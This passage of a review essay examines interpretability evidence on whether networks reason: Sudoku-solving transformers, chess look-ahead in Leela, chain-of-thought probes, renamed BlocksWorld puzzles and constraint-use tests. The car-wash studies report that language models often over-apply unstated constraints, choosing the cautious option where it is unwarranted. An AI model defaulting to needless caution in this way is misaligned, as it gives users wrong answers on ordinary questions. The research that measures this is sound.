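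By the end of the last attention step, the correct digit outranks the other eight in its cell for 98.77% of naked singles, which are cells with exactly one candidate left. The network must still select which cell to fill. In the last MLP, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each fire when one particular cell is a naked single. Ten cells have two such neurons and the other 71 have one. When a neuron fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and leaves those of other cells almost unchanged.

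A uniform boost is enough because the correct digit already has the highest logit in its cell. Suppose the logits for 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the corner of the 4×4 puzzle are 5, 1, 1 and 0, and the highest logit in any other cell is 6. Adding 8 to all four gives 13, 9, 9 and 8, so the network puts a 1 in the corner. The neuron determines which cell to fill, after earlier layers have determined which digit goes there. Shah and colleagues' hints had separated the same two tasks from outside the network.

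The researchers tested the neurons on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, the network was about to fill one cell, and they set that cell's neurons to their average output. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the other naked single rose by only 0.66.

### Why this is more than a probe and a patch

Probing and patching together identify a direction and a change in the output, but not the steps between them. Kniazev and Fijalkow found components that have specific functions in ordinary runs. If a neuron normally fires and the correct move loses most of its probability without it, the network was relying on that neuron. An added vector can look important because it activates a dormant pathway, but that explanation is much less likely here.

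The effects are also as specific as expected. General damage to the network would have hurt the second naked single as well as the first, and removing a head would have made illegal moves more likely across the whole grid. As a further check, the neurons' output weights imply a boost of 3.00 logits, apparently per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 3.8 would then account for the whole drop of 11.4 logits, and the researchers had selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher on naked singles than on cells with any other number of candidates.

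These neurons cover far more cases than the ones in OthelloGPT, which each respond to a few lines of discs. A complete set of local rules would contain about 46 billion rules for each Sudoku cell, but one or two neurons handle all the cases that came up in testing. The network needs a separate copy of the check for each cell, but as in Othello, this is only weak evidence against reasoning.

Kniazev and Fijalkow's account of naked singles is missing a step, so their description of it as "fully mechanistic" is too generous. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the six 4×4 boards showed that no weighted sum of the clues can pick out the naked singles. No group on those boards contains more than one clue, so weighted sums of the group facts fail for the same reason. Some component before the last MLP must therefore combine the facts so that a digit excluded twice counts only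 once, and the detectors must take the result as input. The paper identifies neither that component nor the detectors' inputs.

This step best fits the term "elimination". It could be a compact procedure or a collection of partial rules like those that compute disc colours in OthelloGPT, and the detectors would look the same either way.

The researchers also tested the directions, the heads and the neurons separately, each against the final output. An experiment that linked them would be more convincing. In the 4×4 puzzle, the cell to the right of the corner has the candidates 1 and 2. If an experimenter edited the residual stream to encode a 1 in column 2, the detector for that cell should start firing, and 2 should become the model's top prediction there. This result would show that the decodable facts feed the detectors, not just that both exist in the same network.

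### A patch that works too early

The evidence for the group directions comes from a single patching experiment with 300 boards. The base activation came from the marker that ends the clues. The donor activation came from the next step of the solution, where a digit d had just been placed in a cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow copied the donor's components along three directions, "d is in this row", "d is in this column" and "d is in this box", into the base activation and measured the logit for that same placement. The logit averaged 16.8 before the patch. The table omits two of the later layers, which gave similar results.

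| Layer patched | Drop in logit | Top choice changed | New top choice legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

According to the same paper, the representation is absent in the early layers and appears at layer 4. If the patch works by changing that representation, it should do little before layer 4. Yet in the first three rows, which are for earlier layers, it changes the top choice at least 95% of the time. (The paper numbers the layers from 0 here and from 1 elsewhere, but these three come before layer 4 either way.)

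Strict scoring may explain some of this. A probe family gets credit for a group only if it classifies all nine digits correctly, so directions from early layers could be partly right and still score badly. The drop in the logit does grow as the probes improve, which fits the researchers' account. The share of changed choices is a poor measure because the solver fills naked singles in random order. The network therefore learns to spread its probability over several good moves, and even a small drop can make another move the top choice. The researchers take the legality of the new choices as a sign that the patched state remains coherent, but layer 4 does no better than layer 0 by that measure.

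The donor activation may also encode more than the constraint. If it comes from the token for the new placement, as the description suggests, it encodes that the network has just made this move. Since each cell is filled only once, the patch could lower the logit by marking the move as done. A test of the constraint would instead measure the logits for d in the other cells of the row, column and box.

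The added vector could also act through the network's final step, which compares the residual stream with one output vector for each placement. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that these output vectors are organised by row, column and box. Two placements of the same digit in the same row have output vectors with a cosine of about 0.2, or 0.37 if they also share a box, while those for unrelated placements are nearly perpendicular. The direction for "7 is in row 1" may therefore overlap with the output vectors for all the 7s in row 1. If so, the added vector could persist to the end of the network and directly lower the logits for those placements, without any component using the fact.

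In the later layers, this might be how the network normally enforces the rule. A head that detects the 7 could write a vector that both records it and makes further 7s in the row less likely, so representing the constraint and applying it would be the same operation. In the first layers, the same vector would lower the logits before the network had worked anything out. The overlap would be easy to calculate from the weights and the probes, but the paper doesn't report it.

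The paper also doesn't report patches along random or placebo directions. A good placebo would be an equally large push along the direction for the same digit in an unrelated row, column and box. The researchers acknowledge that their causal evidence for the directions depends on one patching method. Their evidence from the heads and neurons is much stronger, because there they compared the effect with the effect on another region or cell.

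### Hidden singles and guesses

Naked singles, where a cell has only one candidate left, are the easiest kind of move. In the 4×4 puzzle, the last cell of row 1 still has two candidates, 2 and 4, but it must be 4 because no other empty cell in that row can take a 4. This is a hidden single. A detector for naked singles should not fire here, so the network has to find the move some other way. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't explain how it does this, or how it chooses a guess, recognises a contradiction, or recovers the earlier board after backtracking.

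Hidden singles are harder because the solver has to follow one digit across a whole group of cells. Nam, Abdool and colleagues studied them on a 6×6 grid in *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers* (2022). Their three-layer transformer received a cell, a digit and a group, and had to determine whether the digit must go in that cell. It was right on 87.8% of new puzzles when it answered immediately and 99.9% when it first wrote out a check of every other cell in the group.

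The 9×9 network has eight layers, which may be enough to do these checks internally, but its training data never shows them explicitly. It could plausibly eliminate candidates properly for naked singles and rely on a looser collection of patterns for hidden singles. This would be consistent with the definitions, which apply to individual outputs.

Giannoulis and colleagues found that simple rules and at most one well-chosen guess solve about 99.8% of randomly generated Sudoku puzzles. A network can therefore do very well on such puzzles without being able to search deeply.

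### Reasoning or imitating a reasoner

The naked-single detectors are at least a good candidate for reasoning under the definitions, which depend on whether the network's method carries over to unfamiliar cases. A sceptic could say that the solver did the reasoning and the network learned to produce the same moves. But the training data lists only placements and a few markers, with no candidate sets and no statement that a cell has only one digit left. The network learned to detect such cells because doing so helped it predict the solver's moves.

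Imitation can also produce a worse result, in which a model's search history changes decisions it should not affect. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on solver traces for other constraint problems, including 3-SAT, where a solver must find true or false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. The correct choice of whether to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search, so the researchers gave a network pairs of inputs with the same current state but different histories. It chose the same action in 71% of the 3-SAT pairs and 89% of the pairs from a problem similar to map colouring.

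Some of those disagreements are harmless, because several next moves can be equally good. Other results are harder to explain this way. When Phua and colleagues deleted the history and kept the state, the network's success on 3-SAT fell from 16.5% to 4.8%. A network trained on the same data without access to earlier steps solved 93.4% in that test. The current state therefore contained the information the ordinary network needed, but that network had learned to rely on the earlier steps.

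The Sudoku network is far more successful than that, so it may not share the weakness. But it too sees every earlier move, and Kniazev and Fijalkow tested their attention heads at the marker, where there are no earlier moves to use. They did not compare the network's choices on identical boards reached by different routes, for which elimination would give the same candidates each time.

Shah and colleagues conclude that training on the solver's logical sequence of steps is necessary. Their results support this well for ordinary transformers that write one cell at a time, but it is wrong as a general claim. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a network that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Trained on puzzles and finished solutions, without a solver's steps, it solved 55% of a set of extremely hard puzzles. Adding easier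 puzzles to the training data and voting over several attempts raised this to 96.9%. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), direct prediction in a single pass solved none of the puzzles from this benchmark. Enough computation in stages seems to be necessary, whether or not the training data supplies the stages.

Ren and Liu's network learned without a teacher, but it did not learn a general rule. It sometimes failed on a grid with one empty cell, which elimination solves at once. Swapping the digits in a puzzle should not affect whether the network can solve it, yet a vote over nine relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Ren and Liu describe the network as guessing. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the failures on easy grids, which suggests that the network's method had depended on the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

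Such a network sometimes fails a puzzle because it is stopped too early, not because it lacks a method. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) let a related network run for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16. The share of hard puzzles it had solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. The network's internal state kept changing until it found the solution and then largely settled.

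*Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* describes networks that began to represent a maze's layout linearly at about the time they became much better at solving new mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that interventions on such features worked even when more features were active than a real input would produce. The timing in the first study fits the idea that the representation supports a more general method, though another change during training could have caused both. Kniazev and Fijalkow have not yet tracked when their group directions and detectors appear.

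How well a method learned from traces transfers depends on how the new problems differ from those in training. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the steps of a 3-SAT solver. The networks did well on new kinds of problems of familiar sizes, but much less well on longer ones. Nam and colleagues used 6×6 puzzles to train networks on hidden singles for four of the six digits and on simpler tasks for all six. Most of the networks then did no better than chance on hidden singles for the other two digits, although people who learn the technique on some digits apply it to the rest without any loss.

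The cause was that the networks had learned to look for the digit at a fixed position in the text, and that position differed between the tasks. Aligning the positions raised accuracy on the missing digits to 94.4%. The 150,000 test grids for the 9×9 network could not have exposed this kind of problem, because they come from the same collection as the training puzzles, where every digit appears in every part of the grid.

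## Constraints and solutions that are represented but do not decide the output

The Sudoku network makes few mistakes, so the facts that probes recover from it almost always agree with the moves it plays. Cases where the two disagree are a better test of whether a represented fact decides the output. One such case spread online in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

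The models may represent the relevant fact without using it, so the mistake doesn't show that they lack it. A model that answers "drive" may not have used the fact either. It may just give the safer-looking answer to any question of this kind.

### Four versions of each question

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Yubo Li, Ramayya Krishnan and Rema Padman tried to distinguish these possibilities using 100 everyday scenarios. In each, a tempting cue, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated constraint, such as the need to bring the car. Each scenario has four versions, shown here for the car wash.

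| Version | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The user wants to wash the car | Drive |
| Removed | The user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk |
| Explicit | Active, plus a sentence stating that the car must be there | Drive |
| Salience control | Active, plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length | Drive |

The Removed version shows which models default to caution. A model that always answers "drive" gets every Active prompt right and every Removed prompt wrong, while a model that responds to the constraint gets both right. The researchers subtracted accuracy on Removed prompts from accuracy on Active prompts and classed a model as over-applying constraints if the difference was above 10 points. Seven of the 14 models over-applied constraints, five were roughly balanced, and two erred the other way, missing constraints that applied.

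| Model | Active | Removed | Explicit | Salience control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 76.5% | 94.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 86.8% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks much better than Qwen3-14B on Active prompts alone, but it got about 40% of the Removed prompts wrong. Stating the constraint helped all four models. Llama-4 gained 29.4 points over the salience control, which the researchers used as the baseline. More than half of that gain comes from the harm done by the irrelevant sentence in the control, since Llama-4 scored only 13.4 points higher on Explicit prompts than on plain Active ones.

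### Knowledge, symmetry, routing and repair

The researchers then ran four tests on the activations of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge test requires a linear probe to distinguish Active prompts from Removed ones, and the symmetry test requires it to do about equally well on both. The routing test requires the probe's score to predict how far the correct answer leads the tempting one. For the repair test, they copied the whole activation from the Explicit prompt into the Active prompt, at the layer where the probe did best, and measured the change in that lead. They also copied it into the Removed prompt, where the lead should hardly change.

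| Test | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: probe accuracy | 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: gap in accuracy | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing: rank correlation | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair: change on Active prompts | Above +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair: change on Removed prompts | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

A nat is a unit of natural log probability. A gain of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590, while a loss of 0.07 lowers them by about 7%. The researchers conclude that both models represent the constraint but don't reliably use it in the decision. They say a patch can fix this in Qwen3-14B, but that the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B don't use the direction at all.

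The knowledge test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe may have detected differences in wording. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later audited the benchmark that supplied the scenarios. Only 4 of 100 Active and Removed pairs met its standard for a minimal edit, and the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. Each split kept all versions of a scenario together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not memorise scenarios. But if people tend to word the two kinds of prompt differently, that difference would carry over to new scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe already reached 82% at layer 2 of 24, which is early for an inference about what an errand requires. A classifier trained on the text alone, like the one Choo and colleagues used, would help to settle this, but the probe study doesn't report one. The symmetry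 test can't settle it, because a telltale phrase would identify both kinds of prompt equally well.

Failing the routing test is also hard to interpret, because a model that uses the constraint can still fail. Suppose a model used the constraint perfectly, with a probe score of +1 on every Active prompt and −1 on every Removed one, and the correct answer always led by about 5 nats. The score would determine the answer but would be uncorrelated with the lead across both kinds of prompt. With only Active prompts, the score would vary too little to predict much. Both models fail the test at the chosen layer, so failing it can't explain why only one of them responded to the patch.

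### Did the patch carry the constraint?

The repair in Qwen3-14B is the strongest result, but the patch replaced the whole activation at layer 27 of 40, so it could have carried the answer along with the constraint. The Active and Explicit prompts have the same correct answer, so either the constraint or the answer could account for the repair on Active prompts.

Removed prompts separate the two explanations better. If the patch carried the answer "drive", it should push the model towards driving on the gift-card errand about as strongly as it did on the car wash. But the correct answer's lead fell only from 1.66 to 0.82 nats. (This assumes that the researchers scored each prompt against its own correct answer, which fits the model's 76.5% accuracy on Removed prompts.) The patch therefore probably didn't carry the answer alone. However, a patch that carried "the constraint applies here" should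 also have pushed the model towards driving on the gift-card errand.

The result best fits the explanation that the patch carries the general fact in the Explicit prompt, such as "a car wash needs the car", and later layers combine it with the user's goal. If so, Qwen3-14B can use a stated constraint. It remains unclear whether its activations on ordinary Active prompts contain the same information, because the patch came from a different prompt and did not isolate the probe's direction. The averages could also hide scenarios that moved in opposite directions. The researchers mention a control that takes donors from other scenarios, which would show whether the repair needs the right constraint, but they don't report its result.

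The failed repair in GPT-OSS-20B is even weaker evidence. Before any patch, the correct answer led by only 0.05 nats on Removed prompts, yet the model eventually answered 86.8% of them correctly. It normally writes out its reasoning first, so the last token of the prompt probably comes too early to show its final answer. The researchers also don't report the lead on the Explicit prompt, so it is unclear whether there was any difference for the patch to transfer.

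### Pairs that differ by a word

Li and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the patching study, built a stricter set of 100 scenarios. The Active and Removed versions of each scenario differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about carrying something home. Human raters had to agree that the edit changed which choice was better.

All ten models tested over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. They chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials where the constraint was absent, compared with 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on essentially all Active prompts but wrong on 18% of Removed ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, and only slightly. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their ratings also determined which scenarios stayed in the set.

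The stricter pairs support the general finding that a correct answer on an Active prompt can come from a default, but they don't support dividing models cleanly into those that over-apply constraints and those that miss them. GPT-OSS-120B missed constraints more than any other model in the earlier test, but with minimal pairs it erred in both directions, on 13% of Active trials and 24% of Removed ones.

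Grading may have distorted the earlier results too. When Li and colleagues told a language-model judge which constraint each scenario tested, it marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. The earlier study used a different judge, but it reports an impossible Removed accuracy of −2% in an experiment on longer reasoning, where Removed accuracy supposedly fell to 22% or less. The same study found that every prompting strategy it tried, such as asking models to list preconditions first, made them much more biased towards caution. On the minimal pairs, three of those strategies changed the gap between Active and Removed choices by less than six points in all twelve comparisons.

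### A constraint that shifts the answer without settling it

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking as the distance changed. They calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for a trip to the car wash at distance d, and again for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. If the constraint decided the matter, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had similar shapes in every model, with the car-wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount.

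| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Car-wash curve first favours driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint shifts Qwen3-14B toward driving nearly three times as far as it shifts GPT-OSS-120B, yet Qwen3-14B still recommends walking to a nearby car wash, while GPT-OSS-120B recommends driving. GPT-OSS-120B gets the answer right largely because it is only weakly biased toward walking without the constraint. Comparing only their answers would wrongly suggest that GPT-OSS-120B responds more strongly to the constraint.

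A model that followed the rule could still become more confident as the distance grew, because distance is an additional reason to drive. For the car wash, GPT-OSS-120B does correctly favour driving at every distance tested. But when the user needs a flat tyre replaced at a nearby tyre shop, it slightly favours walking at 10 metres, so its answer still depends on the distance cue. Li and colleagues also made the models answer immediately, so the curves describe a quick preference, which written reasoning might correct.

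### Telling a model not to use a word

A model may also break a constraint that the prompt states outright. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. If P₀ is the probability of the word without the instruction, the violation rate roughly follows

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

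This gives about 5% when the model was unlikely to use the word anyway and 45% when it was nearly certain to use it. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

The model usually registers the instruction even when it fails to follow it. Among words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it didn't. Some of that gap is expected, because a failure means that the word stayed likely. In the last layer, the MLP raised the word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Without the instruction, these contributions were nearly the same in both groups.

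To test where the instruction takes effect, Rana ran each prompt with the instruction, then replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the instruction. The table shows the change in the forbidden word's probability.

| Layers patched | When the model complied | When it used the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
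| 18–25 | Rose by 0.01 to 0.07 | Fell by up to 0.15 |
| 26–27 | Rose by 0.24 to 0.38 | Fell by 0.11 to 0.14 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so a patch there reproduces the output of the run without the instruction. The rise of 0.38 therefore only measures how much the instruction had lowered the probability. Patches at earlier layers are more informative. When the model complied, patches up to layer 25 did little, presumably because the remaining layers could still read the instruction at other positions and suppress the word again.

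In failures the sign reverses, and removing the instruction's effect makes the forbidden word less likely. Naming the word had apparently primed the model to use it. But priming occurred in only 27% of all failures, and in 13% of successes. In 40% of failures the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 and the model used it anyway. In the rest, the instruction changed the probability little. The patched sample overrepresents priming because Rana balanced it across levels of P₀. Failures with a P₀ below 0.2, where priming is typical, make up a fifth of that sample but only a tenth of all failures.

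The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures. Rana found errors in the first version of the paper, which also lacked the comparison with successes, and reran every experiment.

### Winning moves that the last layers discard

In the car-wash study, it is uncertain whether the model has worked out the constraint at all. The evidence is better for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose main network chooses a move from the board in one pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network without the search program that normally surrounds it. The study used 22,500 puzzles, each with one winning line, that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not.

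Leela keeps a separate activation for each square, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement activations from boards with a small change that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Patching the target square of the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the square where the donor board differed, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

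One attention head appears to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of its 4,096 attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe, patching and attention results all involve the same squares, which makes them unusually good evidence that a network looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see what happens when it looks ahead and still plays the wrong move.

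Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases in the chess network Leela. They adapted the logit lens, a method that applies a network's output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which move Leela would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. They also checked that, in all of these puzzles, Leela strongly preferred the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played.

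Because some solutions could appear by chance across 15 layers, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. They found a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The third move could be decoded with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching its target square still lowered the odds of the correct first move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move remained the top choice until after the last attention step, so the final MLP displaced it.

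The tests don't establish that look-ahead produced every intermediate solution. The researchers took forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the single attention weight, the move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other routes or simpler heuristics could have kept it first.

Most of the discarded solutions look risky. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela instead plays a quiet move, without a check or a capture. Its own estimate of its winning chances is higher after the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles. Leela's training goal doesn't explain the errors, because the network learns to imitate the results of a search, and that search favours the correct move in 99.4% of these puzzles. The network seems to have learned a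 preference for safe play that is usually sensible but leads it to reject the correct move here.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions did far worse. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain must come from more aggressive play on puzzles that reward it, and not just from restoring dropped solutions. The experiment shows that shifting this preference is enough to bring back most of the forgotten solutions. It is weaker evidence that the preference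 displaced them, and the paper doesn't identify the components that did.

### Answers that form only as the model writes

Leela must produce its move in one pass, but a language model can write out steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), and use them in later passes. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked when the answer first appears inside the model. They gave models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, with three worked examples, and trained linear probes for each variable at every layer and position.

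Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time. Five of the nine models tested on this problem scored exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. The probe for B, a variable that takes one addition to compute, reached 50.5%. Once the model was writing its steps, probes for both variables reached 100%. A variable irrelevant to the question never became easy to decode, so the model apparently computed only the values needed for the answer.

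In patching experiments, the researchers replaced activations in blocks of four layers and one equation with those from a different problem. Replacing activations at the written steps changed the final answer to match the other problem, while replacing those at the original problem statement had little effect. The influence came mostly from the latest step that contained the needed value. The design partly explains this, because the researchers kept the written text fixed while patching, and a model that has just written A = 1 + 5 hardly needs the original equations.

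The finding doesn't hold for every task. Kudo and colleagues discuss a study by Kyle Cox in which probes could predict a model's answer before the model wrote anything, for example on questions about sports, which require knowledge more than intermediate steps. On the study's logical deduction task, early predictions were again poor.

The car wash example could belong to either group. A model might compute the answer "walk" as soon as it reads "50 metres", or it might represent the missing car only while writing its answer. In the second case, probing or patching at the end of the prompt would test the model before its answer is determined. Even when a model writes out its steps, it can lose a result it has already computed. Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama3.2-3B gave a wrong value, their probe had often identified the right one at an earlier position.

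### Two premises under strain

The argument from structured state requires that the output depend on the represented state (premise 2) and that this dependence follow the constraints across cases (premise 3). Premise 2 holds for Qwen3-14B in the car wash case if "depend" means that the constraint changes the scores, since it shifts them by about 7 nats. The model still gives the wrong answer because the short distance has a larger effect on the scores. Premise 3 requires more than premise 2, because the constraint has to outweigh every competing cue whenever it applies and have no effect when it doesn't.

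Many ordinary tests can't detect a failure of premise 3. If the car wash is 10 kilometres away, the distance and the constraint both favour driving, and all seven models in Li and colleagues' comparison choose correctly. A test that can detect the failure has to include short distances, where the cue opposes the constraint, and errands that don't need the car.

Leela presents the opposite problem, because its wrong moves violate premise 3 in its output but don't show that the network lacks a general method for finding the right ones. Look-ahead seems to run in both solved and forgotten puzzles, and a separate preference then determines whether the network plays the move that look-ahead found. To find out whether a network has a general rule, an experimenter needs to test the component that applies the rule as well as the final answer.

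## Tests that separate general rules from stored patterns

Probes and patches do not establish whether a model uses one general rule or many narrow rules that each cover a few cases. Researchers test this by changing problems in ways that should cause errors if the model relies on stored associations but not if it uses a general rule, or by examining what each component of the computation does.

### The same puzzle in different words

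BlocksWorld is a planning puzzle in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the logic but renames everything, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "block A is on block B" becomes "A craves B". The prompt states when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver working from the rules has all the information it needs.

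Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave both versions of 300 four-block puzzles to several language models.

| Model | Ordinary words | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It dates from March 2025, so the table doesn't show how current systems would do. A model is unlikely to guess a complete legal plan, so the 35% score on renamed puzzles is some evidence that QwQ-32B can work from the stated rules. The drop from 96% is harder to interpret because the prompts differ in more than their vocabulary. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the renamed one lists conditions and effects. The researchers also stopped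 each run at 24,576 tokens, and renamed puzzles took about 16,000 on average, so some failures may be unfinished attempts.

Accuracy varied widely with the choice of new words. It was 5% with gardening terms, 14% with legal terms, 47% with a mix of mystical terms and 65% with random strings of letters. Accuracy was highest with the random strings because the model identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the strings back. A high score on a renamed problem can therefore come from recall of the original.

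Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that words with their own coherent meaning make the puzzle's structure harder for the model to identify. That fits the gardening result, but invented words such as "flixate" and "grample" gave only 29%. If misleading meanings were the main obstacle, invented words should have given better results than mystical ones.

### What happens to the renamed actions inside the model

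The same researchers tracked how QwQ-32B represents each action as it reasons. Within a stretch of 100 tokens, they averaged the activations at each mention of an action's name, then subtracted the average for all four actions. Early in the chain of thought, "attack" and the names for the same action in other versions of the prompt had fairly different vectors. The vectors grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens, around when the model moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. Averaging the vectors across the different names gave one vector for each role, such as picking up a block.

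To test whether these vectors help, the researchers inserted them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. At each mention of an action, they replaced the activation h with

h' = (2/3)h + (1/3)v

and rescaled the result to the original length. Here v is the vector for that action from later in successful attempts. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 namings.

| Vector inserted | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
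|---|---|---|
| From the same naming | +1.6 points (p = 0.042) | +0.6 (p = 0.274) |
| Averaged across namings | +1.8 (p = 0.044) | +1.4 (p = 0.021) |
| Random | −0.4 (p = 0.627) | Not reported |

The gains are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than it appears from the p-values, because the researchers ran eight such tests with meaningful vectors and none would pass a standard correction for that many comparisons. Steering added as much as 11 points for the "attack" naming, but that is the best result from four layers.

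The controls also cast doubt on how specific the effect is. In an exploratory test, giving each action another action's vector improved accuracy by a similar amount from layer 30 onwards. In another experiment, the model remained reasonably accurate even when a single vector replaced all the actions, so it can probably recover their roles from elsewhere in the prompt. The best evidence for specificity is that subtracting an action's own vector lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting a mismatched one, with a standard error of about 1.1.

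Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for QwQ-32B, solved none of the renamed puzzles itself. But when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, its representations of the actions converged in almost the same way as QwQ-32B's. Abstract representations of the actions are therefore not enough to solve the puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they write enough text for these representations to form and then use them.

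### Two routes to the same intersection

Besides renaming, which changes the words but keeps the structure, researchers can give a model two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether it treats them alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* because the usual test, whether the next move is legal, is too easy to pass. In one of their examples, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

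"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, so the model should allow the continuations that are valid from one state but not the other only after the sequence that leads to that state. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

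The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. They also tested the models with detours, which replaced some of a model's chosen turns with other legal turns that always left a route to the destination.

| Test | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
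| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (recall) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
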